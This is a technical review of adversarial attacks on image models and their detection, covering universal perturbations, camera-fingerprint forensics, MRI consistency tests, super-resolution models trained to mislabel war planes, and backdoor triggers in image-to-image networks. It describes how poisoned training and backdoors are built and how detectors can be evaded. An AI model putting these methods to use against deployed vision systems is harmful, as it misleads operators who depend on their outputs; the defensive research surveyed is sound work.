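Processing inside the camera also makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the residual has fewer independent values. If it had only one sixteenth as many, the separations for a single image would shrink by roughly a factor of four, to 13 for a known pattern and 2 for an unknown one. When the perturbation is smooth, the filter also removes part of it from the residual along with the scene. This loss is smaller for attacks on super-resolution, which rely on fine detail.

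Leaked detail affects correlation between images less than it affects the energy test, because the edges in unrelated photographs fall in different places. But averaging preserves everything the images have in common, including features unrelated to an attack. Pictures from a fixed surveillance camera share a background, compressed images can share traces of the compression blocks, and every digital camera adds its own faint fixed pattern.

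### Evidence from camera identification

Forensic laboratories use the camera's own pattern, which comes from manufacturing flaws that make some pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others, to find out which camera took a photograph. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* writes the image I as

I = I⁰ + I⁰K + Γ

where I⁰ is the noise-free picture, K is the pattern of pixel differences and Γ is all other noise.

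The method follows almost the same steps as the calculation above. The examiner takes a set of photographs from one camera, subtracts a denoised version from each, and combines the residuals into a fingerprint. A simple version averages the residuals pixel by pixel, while *On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks* (2020) uses a maximum-likelihood estimate. The examiner then correlates the fingerprint with the disputed photograph's residual and compares the result with a threshold. *Device-based Image Matching with Similarity Learning by Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) defines pattern noise as the noise that remains after frames are averaged. Averaging mostly cancels shot noise, the random variation in the arriving light.

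*Forensic Camera Identification* credits a test on 1,053,580 compressed Flickr photographs with standardising the method for use in court. The photographs came from about 6,896 cameras of more than 150 models. The test is strong evidence that averaging can recover a weak fixed pattern from ordinary pictures, even though their residuals are not white noise, but it does not show that 25 pictures are enough. *Rethinking Image Sensor Noise for Forensic Advantage* (2018) says that leaked scene detail requires large samples of images specially made to keep the contamination low.

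The camera's fingerprint also makes a universal perturbation harder for a defender to detect, because the averaged residual of clean photographs from one camera already contains a fixed pattern. The defender can compare the average with one from before the suspected attack, or use dark pictures. The fingerprint term I⁰K nearly vanishes in dark areas, whereas a universal perturbation adds the same amount everywhere except where clipping removes it. Sensors also have a fixed dark signal, which the defender would have to allow for when using dark pictures.

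Forensic examiners discard the smooth components of the residual because dust, optical surfaces and zoom settings can cause them. A defender who used the forensic method unchanged would therefore miss a low-frequency universal pattern.

A recovered pattern may reveal the attacker's goal. Zhang, Benz and colleagues show universal patterns that make classifiers label any photograph a sea lion. With the contrast turned up, the patterns look like sea lions to a person. A pattern that only spoils a reconstruction has no such target and would probably look like plain texture.

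### Detectors trained on attacked images

Akhtar, Liu and Mian described what they call the first dedicated defence against universal patterns in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. It protects image classifiers, and its detector uses a learned residual. A small network, the perturbation rectifying network, sits in front of the classifier. It is trained to alter attacked images so that the classifier, which stays fixed, gives them the same labels as their clean versions.

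The detector takes the difference between the rectifying network's input and output, which is what the network removed, and converts it to greyscale. It then computes the discrete cosine transform of this difference, which splits it into spatial frequencies. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of data, uses the strengths of those frequencies to classify the image as attacked or not.

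Akhtar and colleagues computed 50 universal patterns for each of three classifiers, half with a maximum norm of 10 and half with a Euclidean norm of 2,000. They kept five patterns of each type for testing and used the rest, plus synthetic variations, for training. The test set contained 10,000 new photographs, about half of them with one of the unseen patterns. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the detector judged correctly.

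| Classifier | Euclidean patterns, trained on the same type | Maximum-norm patterns, trained on the same type | Euclidean patterns, trained on the other type | Maximum-norm patterns, trained on the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 94.6 | 98.5 | 92.4 | 81.3 |
| CaffeNet | 98.1 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 97.9 |
| VGG-F | 92.5 | 98.6 | 92.5 | 98.1 |

The detector had never seen the test patterns, so it must have learned features that universal patterns share. But all of them came from the 2016 algorithm, and patterns from a different algorithm could look different. The drop to 81.3% shows that even a change of norm can affect detection. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the drop to the lower energy of GoogLeNet's maximum-norm patterns, whose Euclidean norm averaged about 2,400, compared with about 2,850 for the other two networks.

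These perturbations are much stronger than the one in the calculation, since a Euclidean norm of 2,000 amounts to about 5 grey levels per value. With ideal noise of the same size, energy alone would separate attacked from clean photographs by about 290 standard deviations. The detector still misjudged between 1.4% and 7.5% of photographs when it had trained on the right type of pattern. Some of those errors may come from the detector's design, but the ideal figure for a single image is a poor guide to detection in practice.

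A detector with a given accuracy is more useful against a universal attack than against an occasional per-image one. Suppose it classifies 98% of clean images and 98% of attacked images correctly. If a universal pattern is added to every image, the share of images that trigger an alarm jumps from 2% to 98%, which the operator would easily notice. If only one image in a thousand carries a per-image perturbation, fewer than 5% of the alarms are real, and the operator will probably learn to ignore them.

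Other detectors check the image for unusual frequencies. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so even a faint perturbation can greatly increase the energy at high ones. Concentrating a perturbation in fewer frequencies also makes it easier to detect in white noise. If the perturbation in the calculation puts all its energy into a quarter of the frequencies, it raises the energy there by 16% instead of 4%, and the ideal separation doubles to about 14. This kind of test works on a single image and doesn't depend on the pattern's exact position, so it suits per-image perturbations that share only their frequencies.

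*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector trained on the strength of each frequency in the input and reports that it recognised three common attacks on classifiers. A second version, which also uses the phases of the frequencies in the classifier's internal feature maps, improved on earlier detectors for five attacks.

In *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, Shah, Khakhi and colleagues (2021) built a detector that combines the strengths and phases of the input's frequencies with its entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. The detector was 99% accurate against two gradient-sign attacks on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. Its accuracy fell to 50% against the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet, which is no better than guessing if half the images were attacked.

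The attacks and the photographs changed together, so these figures don't show which caused the fall. The attacks are a plausible cause, because gradient-sign attacks use most of a fixed perturbation budget, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In the energy test, a perturbation one third as strong is nine times harder to separate from noise.

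Attacks on super-resolution rely on high frequencies, so a frequency test should work well for detecting them. The spectral test by Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen covers a different case, in which the super-resolution model itself adds the perturbation.

### Detecting attacks on MRI data

An MRI reconstruction offers another kind of test, because the defender can simulate the scanner. Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, use this to check whether a reconstruction is consistent with itself:

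1. Reconstruct an image from the measured frequencies as usual.
2. Simulate a new scan of that image which skips a different set of frequencies, and add a little noise.
3. Reconstruct a second image from the simulated data with the same network.
4. Compare each image with the frequencies that the scanner originally measured. If the second image fits them much worse than the first, report an attack.

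Because these networks repeatedly correct the image towards the measured data, the first image fits the measured frequencies well even under attack. Saberi and colleagues prove that the change at those frequencies is at most a constant times the size of the perturbation. If a small perturbation does serious damage, most of that damage must be at the frequencies that the scanner skipped and the network filled in. The simulated scan samples some of these damaged frequencies as data, so the second image conflicts with the original measurements.

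They tried the test on knee and brain scans from fastMRI, sampled at a quarter of the frequencies with 15 or 20 receiver coils. The perturbations came from one-step and iterative gradient-sign attacks, with budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 on normalised images. Plots of the difference between the two errors show a clear separation between attacked and clean scans, provided each dataset has its own threshold. A hospital could set the threshold in advance for its own network and protocol, but might need a new one after changing either.

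This test measures the damage instead of looking for the perturbation, so it doesn't require knowing the noise variance to within a few per cent. It also works on a single scan, whether the perturbation is universal or per-image, so a per-image attack loses most of its statistical advantage. The test is probably worse at detecting local damage. The attacks in the experiment maximised the error over the whole image, and a change confined to one ligament would have less effect on the image's overall frequencies.

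An alarm would not prove that anyone attacked the scanner. Electrical faults can add spikes to the frequency data, and strong spikes appear as a herringbone pattern in the image. In another experiment, Saberi and colleagues added 25 weaker spikes, each at most 6% of the strongest measured value, and chose their strengths to do the most damage. The zero-filled image looked unchanged, but the network's reconstruction got worse. A real fault would rarely produce such harmful values, but if it did, the consistency test would probably flag it too.

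Buğday and colleagues tried a simpler method, with less success. They reconstructed the same data with a network and with total-variation minimisation, assuming that the classical method would not invent details. If the network did, the two images should differ more than usual. They measured the difference by PSNR, SSIM and normalised error, but the values for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely. The only partial exception was SSIM for the U-Net on brain scans.

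The attack wasn't designed to keep these values normal, so the more likely explanation is that the two methods already produce quite different images from clean data, and that the difference varies from scan to scan. This is the same problem as the unknown noise variance, with disagreement between methods in place of noise. Saberi and colleagues compare the network with itself, which removes much of that variation. But they also used different perturbations, which targeted the whole image, so the two experiments don't establish that their test would have caught Buğday and colleagues' false lines.

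Buğday and colleagues did not train their own detector, because attackers who know how a detector works have usually been able to adapt to it. Averaging is harder to adapt to than most tests, because a universal attack depends on the repetition that averaging detects.

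## Super-resolution models trained to add the perturbation themselves

In the Oak Ridge report of October 2025, Reid and colleagues tried four ways to embed an attack in the model's weights, all in the same pipeline: per-image perturbations, a universal perturbation, and two training objectives that prescribe no perturbation. Only the fourth attempt successfully targeted the chosen class without severely affecting the others.

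The pipeline began with SwinIR, a transformer-based network that doubled each image's width and height. Its output went to YOLOv11, a classifier fine-tuned to distinguish 43 classes, of which 40 were vehicles and the other three were sharks, strawberries and triceratops. The attacker had white-box access to the classifier but would not see or modify any image after releasing the model.

### Teaching the model to copy a perturbation

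In their first two attempts, Reid and colleagues poisoned the training data without a trigger. For each low-resolution image y, they replaced the high-resolution target x with x + δ, where δ is a perturbation that fools the classifier.

The first attempt used the Carlini-Wagner attack to compute a separate perturbation δ for each training image. These perturbations were faint and fooled the classifier with high confidence when added directly to an image, but a super-resolution model trained on the altered images did not learn to fool it. Reid and colleagues explain that each perturbation depends on the image and its class, while training rewards only closeness to the high-resolution image, regardless of class. The model therefore could not learn when to insert a perturbation or which one to insert.

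A simplified calculation illustrates the difficulty. A model that minimises squared distance learns to return the average of all the training targets that fit its input:

f(y) = E[x | y] + E[δ | y]

The attack works only if the second term does not average out to nearly zero. However, per-image perturbations come from a classifier's gradients, which can change sign between two similar images. Where the signs differ, the average perturbation is close to zero, and the model learns little more than the clean image. A large enough network with enough data might still learn the rule that links each image to its perturbation, as the experiment only shows that the model did not learn it through ordinary fine-tuning.

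A universal perturbation avoids this problem because δ is the same for every image, so its average is δ itself. In the second attempt, Reid and colleagues used the 2016 algorithm to compute one pattern with a maximum norm of 10 grey levels, and added it to all the high-resolution training images. The model learned to add the pattern, and the classifier's accuracy on the model's outputs fell from 90% to 62%. The errors occurred in all classes, so an operator would soon notice the attack.

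The search for the pattern aimed to change 90% of the labels, but accuracy fell by much less. Reid and colleagues do not discuss this difference. One possible reason is that SwinIR treats all positions in an image nearly alike, so it could learn the pattern's general texture but would have difficulty reproducing each part in the right place. Averaging the difference between attacked and clean outputs over many images would show how much of the original pattern survived.

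### Changing the goal instead of the data

The third and fourth attempts used clean training images and included the classifier in training. The third used what Reid and colleagues call a shrouding loss, which penalized both the probability that the classifier gave to a chosen source class and the difference between the output and the true image.

The shrouding loss stopped the classifier from recognising the source class but, like the universal pattern, it also destroyed accuracy on the other classes. This was predictable, because the loss does not reward correct labels for those classes. A texture that disrupts classification of every class lowers the source-class probability just as well as a selective one.

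The fourth attempt added the missing reward by changing the labels. War planes were the source class and tractor trailers the target class. During training, each war plane had the label "tractor trailer", and every other image kept its correct label. The training then minimised

classification error on these labels + λ · difference from the true image

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards one specific mistake on war planes and correct answers on the other 42 classes. The second keeps the output close to the real picture.

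This attempt probably worked better than Carlini-Wagner poisoning because neither term in the loss specifies what the perturbation should look like. Many different changes would make the classifier misclassify a given war plane. Training on poisoned data required the network to reproduce one of them pixel by pixel, whereas the new loss lets it use any change that has the right effect, including those it can easily produce.

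Reid and colleagues tested two versions of the model, saved at different points in the same training run, on 50 images per class. One had the strongest attack on a separate validation set, and the other had the best image quality.

| Label given to war planes | Original images | Strongest attack | Best image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| War plane | 82% | 10% | 36% |
| Tractor trailer | not reported | 36% | 28% |
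| Any other class | not reported | 54% | 36% |

The stronger version obviously distorted the colours of the example plane. The other version's changes were subtler but still visible on close inspection. Both versions were better at getting war planes mislabeled than at getting them labeled as tractor trailers, which happened to fewer than half of the mislabeled planes.

Over all 43 classes, accuracy was 87.3% on the original images and 84.6% on the outputs of the stronger version. The classes were equally large, so the collapse on war planes accounts for 1.7 points of the 2.7-point drop. The other classes lost about one point each on average. Some of their loss may have nothing to do with the attack, because Reid and colleagues compared the outputs with the original photographs rather than with the outputs of a clean super-resolution model. An operator who tracked only overall accuracy could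 easily miss this attack, but counting errors by class would expose it.

The 36% is 18 of 50 war planes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%. The fall from 82% is far too large to be chance, but the exact strength of the subtler version is uncertain.

### Five classes and twenty

In February 2026, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues applied the same idea to SwinIR, EDSR (a convolutional network) and SRCNN (an early network with three layers). They named it AdvSR, for adversarial super-resolution. This time each attacked model had a clean counterpart, fine-tuned without the classification term, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the attack. They extended the image-quality term to compare features extracted by another network as well as pixels.

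They tested each model with a 5-class and a 20-class version of YOLOv11, again using 50 test images per class. The PSNR values are averages, computed against the true images.

| Classes | Network | War planes labeled tractor trailers | War planes given any wrong label | Accuracy on other classes | PSNR, clean model | PSNR, attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SRCNN | 82% | 82% | 97.0% | 26.59 dB | 25.99 dB |
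| 5 | EDSR | 68% | 68% | 97.5% | 27.50 dB | 26.31 dB |
| 5 | SwinIR | 80% | 80% | 98.0% | 27.34 dB | 27.59 dB |
| 20 | SRCNN | 24% | 40% | 84.7% | 26.12 dB | 23.44 dB |
| 20 | EDSR | 14% | 34% | 87.8% | 26.85 dB | 20.33 dB |
| 20 | SwinIR | 26% | 60% | 85.4% | 26.05 dB | 20.57 dB |

With five classes, every mislabeled war plane was classified as a tractor trailer, compared with 4% of war planes after upscaling by a clean model, and accuracy on the other classes fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Image quality fell least with SwinIR. Its score on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to a person, rose only from 0.12 to 0.14, while SRCNN's rose from 0.15 to 0.26.

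With 20 classes, the attack was weaker and easier to see. Clean models already led to wrong labels for 10% to 12% of the war planes, so the attack on EDSR added only 24 percentage points. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 2 to 5 points. The outputs had visible artefacts and colour distortion, and SwinIR's SSIM to the true images dropped from 0.84 to 0.48.

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The larger classifier may be harder to fool, and war planes made up only 5% of the training images instead of 20%, which made the two terms of the loss harder to balance. They gave image quality less weight to compensate, so some of the extra distortion may come from that choice rather than the number of classes.

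The Oak Ridge results also suggest that the number of classes is not the whole explanation. With 43 classes, the stronger SwinIR version led to wrong labels for 90% of the war planes and the intended label for 36%. Both rates are higher than the AdvSR figures for SwinIR with 20 classes. The two studies used different image-quality terms and chose their final models differently, so their results do not establish a trend from 5 to 20 to 43 classes.

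The success rates do not support ranking the three networks by how easy they are to attack. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues call SwinIR the easiest, which surprised them because one might expect a larger network to be more robust. But with five classes, SwinIR and SRCNN differ by one war plane, and the six-plane gap between SwinIR and EDSR could be chance. SwinIR stands out for image quality with five classes, but with 20 classes its attacked outputs had the lowest SSIM of the three.

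These figures all concern one type of classifier and one pair of classes. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues picked war planes and tractor trailers because they look so different, which makes a success more impressive. Two similar classes might be easier to confuse, but nobody has reported testing this. In September 2026, Reid and colleagues wrote that a refined AdvSR attack handles more classes, is harder to see and works on images of any size. They show examples but give no success rates.

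### One set of weights, many perturbations

AdvSR is neither a universal perturbation nor a per-image search. If M is the attacked model and M₀ its clean counterpart, the change that the attack makes to the output is

δ(y) = M(y) − M₀(y)

The perturbation varies with the input image, but the attacker does no further computation for a new image, because the trained weights produce the perturbation when the user runs the model. In the five-class examples, it appears as faint artefacts along edges and in plain backgrounds.

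The attack's aim depends on the image's class. The model should alter an image of a war plane so that it is labeled "tractor trailer", but alter an image of a strawberry without changing its label. Some other attacks have a similar class-dependent aim but add the same pattern to every image.

In the 20-class results, the AdvSR version of SwinIR must distort many images of classes other than war planes, without changing most of their labels. Its average PSNR fell by about 5.5 dB, and only one test image in 20 showed a war plane. If only those images had changed, each would have had to lose about 110 dB, but a typical clean output had a PSNR of only about 26 dB.

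The attacked network might recognise war planes in some sense and treat them differently, or it might add similar texture to every image, which happens to push mainly war planes across a decision boundary. The published results fit both explanations, but comparing δ(y) between classes would help distinguish them. Either way, a defender may be able to detect an attacked model from its outputs on other kinds of image.

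### Detecting AdvSR from the spectrum

The September 2026 detector by Reid and colleagues looks for the attack in the frequency content of the output:

1. Convert the super-resolved image to a single brightness channel and compute its Fourier transform, X(u, v).
2. Divide the frequencies into 256 rings around the zero frequency, from coarse structure to the finest detail, and average the power |X(u, v)|² in each ring.
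3. Pass the 256 averages to XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees and here decides whether a clean or an attacked model produced the image.

The averages form the radially averaged power spectrum, which records how much power the image has at each level of detail, regardless of direction or position. The detector needs only the output image, not the classifier or the super-resolution model. This makes the task harder, because a clean super-resolution model also adds fine detail, which the detector has to tell apart from the perturbation.

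Reid and colleagues compared the ring-average detector with two detectors from *SpectralDefense* that treat each frequency of an image separately, one using its strength and the other its phase. They trained the detectors on outputs from the tested network, from the other two networks only, or from all three. The table gives the percentage of images that the ring-average and strength detectors classified correctly. Half of the images came from attacked models, so guessing would score 50%.

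| Detector | Training data | SRCNN | EDSR | SwinIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring averages | Same network | 84.5 | 97.0 | 96.2 |
| Ring averages | Other two networks | 50.0 | 96.6 | 86.4 |
| Ring averages | All three networks | 85.6 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Strength of each frequency | Same network | 89.0 | 88.6 | 91.7 |
| Strength of each frequency | Other two networks | 57.6 | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| Strength of each frequency | All three networks | 84.8 | 81.8 | 86.0 |

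The phase detector scored between 46% and 53% throughout, so it was useless here. The ring averages did best in most cases, but this doesn't prove they are the better feature. The *SpectralDefense* detectors use logistic regression, a simpler method than XGBoost, and Reid and colleagues didn't test each feature with both methods.

When the ring-average detector had not trained on SRCNN, it classified every attacked SRCNN image as clean. A different alarm threshold would not have helped much, because the area under the curve was 0.564, where 0.5 is chance. This area measures how well a detector ranks attacked images above clean ones across all thresholds.

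The spectra explain the failure. Attacked versions of EDSR and SwinIR produce much more power than clean ones at the highest frequencies, while the attacked SRCNN produces less than its clean counterpart at most of them. A detector trained to rely on excess power will therefore classify the attacked SRCNN's outputs as clean. Reid and colleagues also calculated how much each ring contributed to the detector's decisions. The highest frequencies contributed most for EDSR and SwinIR, but the contributions were spread across more frequencies for SRCNN.

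Adding SRCNN to the training data raised accuracy from 50.0% to 85.6%, and Reid and colleagues conclude that the lapse can be corrected. That is true for a known network, and a defender who downloads a model usually knows its architecture and could train clean and attacked copies to learn from. But the defender does not know how the attacker trained the suspect model, and a different loss might leave a different spectrum. The experiments covered one family of attacks and one five-class set of photographs, so they cannot show how often this would matter.

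When the detector can recognise an attack, checking several of a model's outputs should show whether the model was attacked much more reliably than checking one. Based on the reported scores for SRCNN, the detector trained on that network missed about 19% of attacked images. If those errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 images would miss an attacked model less than once in a thousand times. Voting would not have helped the detector trained without SRCNN, because it classified every attacked image as clean.

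### Backdoors wait for a trigger

The trigger for an AdvSR model is, in effect, the subject of the picture, whereas a backdoored model responds to a mark in the input. A buyer who tests the AdvSR model and the affected classifier on enough images of war planes will therefore see the errors. Testing a backdoored model on clean images reveals little, whatever their subject.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, used a universal perturbation as the trigger. Before training the backdoor, they computed one pattern, with a maximum norm of 15 grey levels, that already pushed a network's outputs towards a chosen picture of a bug. They then trained the network to return that picture whenever the pattern was present and to work normally otherwise.

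The backdoored ESRGAN model's SSIM to the true images was 0.87 on clean inputs, the same as the clean model's. On triggered inputs, its SSIM to the bug picture was 0.997. Five other triggers, including a small patch and a colour shift, reached only 0.27 to 0.75. However, a fixed sample of random noise reached 0.991, so the trigger does not always have to be adversarial. Jiang and colleagues report that only the universal perturbation worked well on all five super-resolution networks they tested.

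Random noise was a much worse trigger for denoising than the universal perturbation. It cut the SSIM of ESRGAN's clean outputs from 0.91 to 0.59, while the universal perturbation left it at 0.91. A denoiser has to remove random noise, so training it to treat one noise sample as a signal probably interferes with denoising.

Another of their experiments resembles the second Oak Ridge attempt. They trained denoisers to add a universal pattern that fools classifiers, but only when the trigger is present. They computed the pattern on one classifier, ResNet152, and tested it on three others. The classifiers labeled between 72% and 86% of the triggered images differently from the noise-free originals. Without the trigger, classification accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy with a clean denoiser.

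Some of the changed labels would probably have changed anyway, because denoising is imperfect and the three classifiers were right on only 64% to 72% of cleanly denoised images. The Oak Ridge universal pattern was conspicuous because it harmed every image, and the trigger still solves that problem. The experiment also shows that the attack transfers to other classifiers, which the AdvSR experiments did not test. Fine-tuning the backdoored networks on clean images did not remove the backdoor that produces the bug picture.

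Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker trains and publishes the model. *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks reference-based super-resolution by poisoning a public dataset, which requires less control. The trigger is in the high-resolution reference picture, so the low-resolution image stays clean, as in *RefSR-Adv*. For the network MASA-SR, a photographic filter worked well as the trigger. On one test set, the triggered outputs matched the attacker's chosen picture at 30.76 dB, and the quality of ordinary outputs fell by only 0.83 dB. A colour shift failed as a trigger, reaching 9.35 dB, possibly because MASA-SR's training randomly varies colours and so teaches the network to ignore them.

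The results for the second network, TTSR, are much less convincing. No trigger brought its outputs above 16.30 dB against the chosen picture, which corresponds to a typical error of about 39 grey levels. Its ordinary outputs also got worse, by between 3.8 and 9.6 dB on a set of manga drawings. Yang and colleagues conclude that most triggers compromised the models, but their figures support this only for MASA-SR.

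Such poisoned data is also easy to spot, because the high-resolution half of each poisoned pair shows the wrong picture. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) changes the high-resolution images only slightly, so that a network extracts features from them similar to those of the attacker's chosen picture. The altered images had a PSNR of 28.97 dB against the originals, compared with 5.25 dB for the method of Jiang and colleagues. Guo and colleagues describe them as almost identical to the originals, although an SSIM of 0.69 suggests a careful comparison would find differences.

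The resulting models return an image with some features of the chosen picture, rather than the picture itself. Another network, which was right 92% of the time, was used to check whether those features were present. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 81% to 90% of triggered images across five super-resolution models and three test sets.

Guo and colleagues optimise their trigger separately for each image, but they also tested a universal perturbation as the trigger. It succeeded on 68% to 80% of images, 10 to 15 percentage points fewer than the per-image trigger in every test. Using the same perturbation for every image may not be the only cause of this gap, because one trigger pushes the output towards a chosen picture and the other maximises error. The per-image trigger took about 71 seconds to compute for one image, while an attacker can reuse the universal one without further computation.

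## Designs between the two

A weight-embedded attack adapts to each image without further computation, but it requires the attacker to get people to use the altered model. An attacker who can change only the input can use designs that fall between one pattern for all images and a new search for each. The table orders these designs by how much of the attack depends on the image.

| Design | What depends on the image | What the attacker needs at the time of use |
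|---|---|---|
| Class-selective pattern | Only the effect | A way to add the pattern |
| Set of patterns | Which pattern the attacker adds | The image and a rule for choosing |
| Dictionary | The mixture of stored patterns | The image and the model's gradients |
| Generator | The whole perturbation | The image and the generator network |

To prepare any of these, an attacker needs white-box access to the target model or a similar model from which the perturbation transfers. Nearly all the experiments below were on classifiers, so their implications for reconstruction models are mostly inferred.

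### One pattern that harms chosen classes

A fixed pattern can affect some classes much more than others. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, looked for a pattern δ within the budget that meets two conditions, where k(x) is again the classifier's label:

k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) for most images x of the chosen classes

k(x + δ) = k(x) for most other images

A pattern fitted only to images of the chosen classes also causes errors on other classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, a pattern fitted to five classes cut accuracy from 65.2% to 2.0% on those classes and from 70.4% to 16.8% on the other 95. The search therefore needs a second term that penalises changed labels outside the chosen classes. With that term, accuracy fell to 16.4% on the five classes and 53.1% on the rest.

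The table shows some results on ImageNet, where each pattern targeted three related classes with a budget of 15 grey levels.

| Network | Chosen classes | Accuracy on chosen classes | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | Aircraft | 86.0% → 7.3% | 78.3% → 62.2% |
| ResNet50 | Aircraft | 84.0% → 18.7% | 76.1% → 59.3% |
| ResNet50 | Frogs | 75.3% → 23.3% | 76.1% → 57.6% |
| VGG16 | Aircraft | 78.0% → 8.7% | 71.6% → 53.9% |
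| VGG16 | Space objects | 56.7% → 36.7% | 71.6% → 53.1% |

The attack on space objects was hardly selective, since it lowered accuracy by 20.0 points on the chosen classes and 18.5 points on the others. On CIFAR-100, the patterns were most selective when the number of chosen classes was either at most 10 or more than 90.

The attack is more covert than an ordinary universal one, as Zhang and colleagues say, but accuracy on the other 997 ImageNet classes still fell by 13 to 20 points when they attacked the network they had computed the pattern for. For the aircraft pattern on ResNet50, the overall error rate rose from about 24% to 41%. An operator with about 60 correctly labelled images could distinguish that rise from chance at three standard deviations. Such a pattern would be much harder to notice if it lowered accuracy on other classes by only one or two points.

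Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also fixed the wrong label. Their search minimises

loss for labeling the source class as the target class + α · loss for keeping the other labels

where α sets how much the other classes count. They measured how many source images the classifier moved to the target class, and how many images from other classes it moved there by accident. Neither number includes other kinds of mistake, so the attack's total effect on accuracy is unknown.

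With a budget of 15, about 75% of source images on ImageNet received the target label, as did 16% of images from other classes. On satellite images and photographs of household objects, the figures were over 94% and around 30%. The gap was widest on German traffic signs, where, for one pair of signs, the pattern moved every source image to the target class but at most 1.6% of the others. Benz and colleagues suggest that this is because signs of the same class look similar.

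Changing α shifts the trade-off between the attack's success and its stealth. The next table gives the share of images labeled as the target class in a test of this trade-off.

| Weight α | ImageNet, source class | ImageNet, other classes | CIFAR-10, source class | CIFAR-10, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 60.6% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 31.5% | 90.1% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 94.0% | 21.4% | 84.6% | 28.0% |
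| 2 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 70.8% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 5.1% |

The accidental moves are easier to notice than ordinary errors because they all produce the same label. If 1,000 classes are equally common, a classifier normally gives each label to about 0.1% of images. At the average ImageNet rate, the target label would rise to about 16%, and nearly all of those images would come from classes that the attacker wanted to leave alone. An operator could see this by counting how often each label appears, without knowing the correct labels. With 43 equally common traffic signs and the results above, the target label would rise only from 2.3% to about 6%, and a normal change in the signs along the road might cause a similar rise.

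The same method can produce a printed patch. In three tests, a patch moved 80% to 96% of source images to the target class, but it also moved 42% to 45% of the others, so it is not very selective. It is also plainly visible, so it lacks the advantage of a faint perturbation.

Class-selective patterns therefore differ from ordinary universal ones mainly in behaviour. They are at least as visible in a single image, since a budget of 15 allows the PSNR to fall to 24.6 dB. They also leave the same statistical traces, because every image carries the same pattern whether or not its label changes, so a defender can average the residuals of all the images, including those that are correctly labeled.

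### Several patterns to choose from

An attacker who can see each image may do better with several patterns. For L patterns, the search becomes

maximise (1/N) · Σᵢ maxₗ damage(yᵢ, δₗ) over δ₁, …, δ_L with ‖δₗ‖ ≤ ε

so each of the N sample images counts only under the pattern that damages it most. L = 1 gives a universal perturbation. With L = N, every sample image can have its own perturbation. In between, adding a pattern can never reduce the best possible average, because the attacker can ignore it.

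*Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) introduced this design for classifiers and reports experiments that support the link between universal and per-image attacks as the number of patterns, L, grows. Even if L equals the number of sample images, an attack on a new image must use a perturbation fitted to a different one, so a finite set may not be as strong as a perturbation computed for the new image.

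A revised version of the work addresses new images with a theoretical bound. Patracone, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretically Grounded Extension of Universal Attacks from the Attacker's Viewpoint*, bound how well a set of patterns will fool a given classifier on images outside the sample. The form of the bound is classical. If success on each image is a number between 0 and 1, bounds of this type usually say that, with probability at least 1 − η,

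average success on new images ≥ average success on the sample − 2R − √(ln(1/η) / 2N)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available choices could fit random noise. In ordinary machine learning, these are the models that training could produce. Here the model is fixed and the attacker chooses the perturbation, so R depends on the set of allowed perturbations.

The last term depends only on the sample size and the chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, it is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images but 12 points for 100, the number of photographs that Choi and colleagues used. R is added to this, and by a standard result it is at most L times as large for L patterns as for one. Bounds like this are often too loose to predict actual results, but they show why an attacker who wants the flexibility of a larger set may need more sample images before success on them is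 good evidence of success on new ones.

Li, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Cocktail Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tested a set of five patterns with a small selection network that chooses one for each image. They divide the sample images into five groups and fit one pattern to each. Finding the best division is NP-hard (no efficient exact method is known), so they replace the fixed groups with probabilities from the selection network and train that network and the patterns together.

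They fitted the patterns on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. The table gives the fooling rates for ResNet-50 with one of the four universal methods they applied the design to. The last column is for the image-dependent generator of Poursaeed and colleagues.

| Budget | One pattern | Five patterns, fitted separately | Five patterns, fitted together | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
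| 2 | 21.6% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 72.7% | 76.6% | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 96.8% | 99.0% | 96.5% |

Five patterns fitted separately helped little because they mostly fooled the classifier on the same images. Li and colleagues measured this overlap for sets of three patterns with a budget of 6. From their figures, a single separately fitted pattern fools the classifier on about 72% of images, and choosing the better of two such patterns for each image would raise this only to about 75%. Two patterns fitted together fool it on only about 70% each, but on about 82% when the better one is chosen for each image.

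A generator could reproduce the set's five patterns and choices, so its lower score must come from training. The score does not mean that five patterns are stronger than any per-image perturbation. Choosing one of five patterns is much easier for a network than computing every pixel of a perturbation.

At attack time, the attacker needs the image and the selection network, but not the classifier. Selection took about 2.4 milliseconds per image, compared with less than 0.1 for adding a single pattern and about 10 for running the generator.

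### How a larger set changes the evidence

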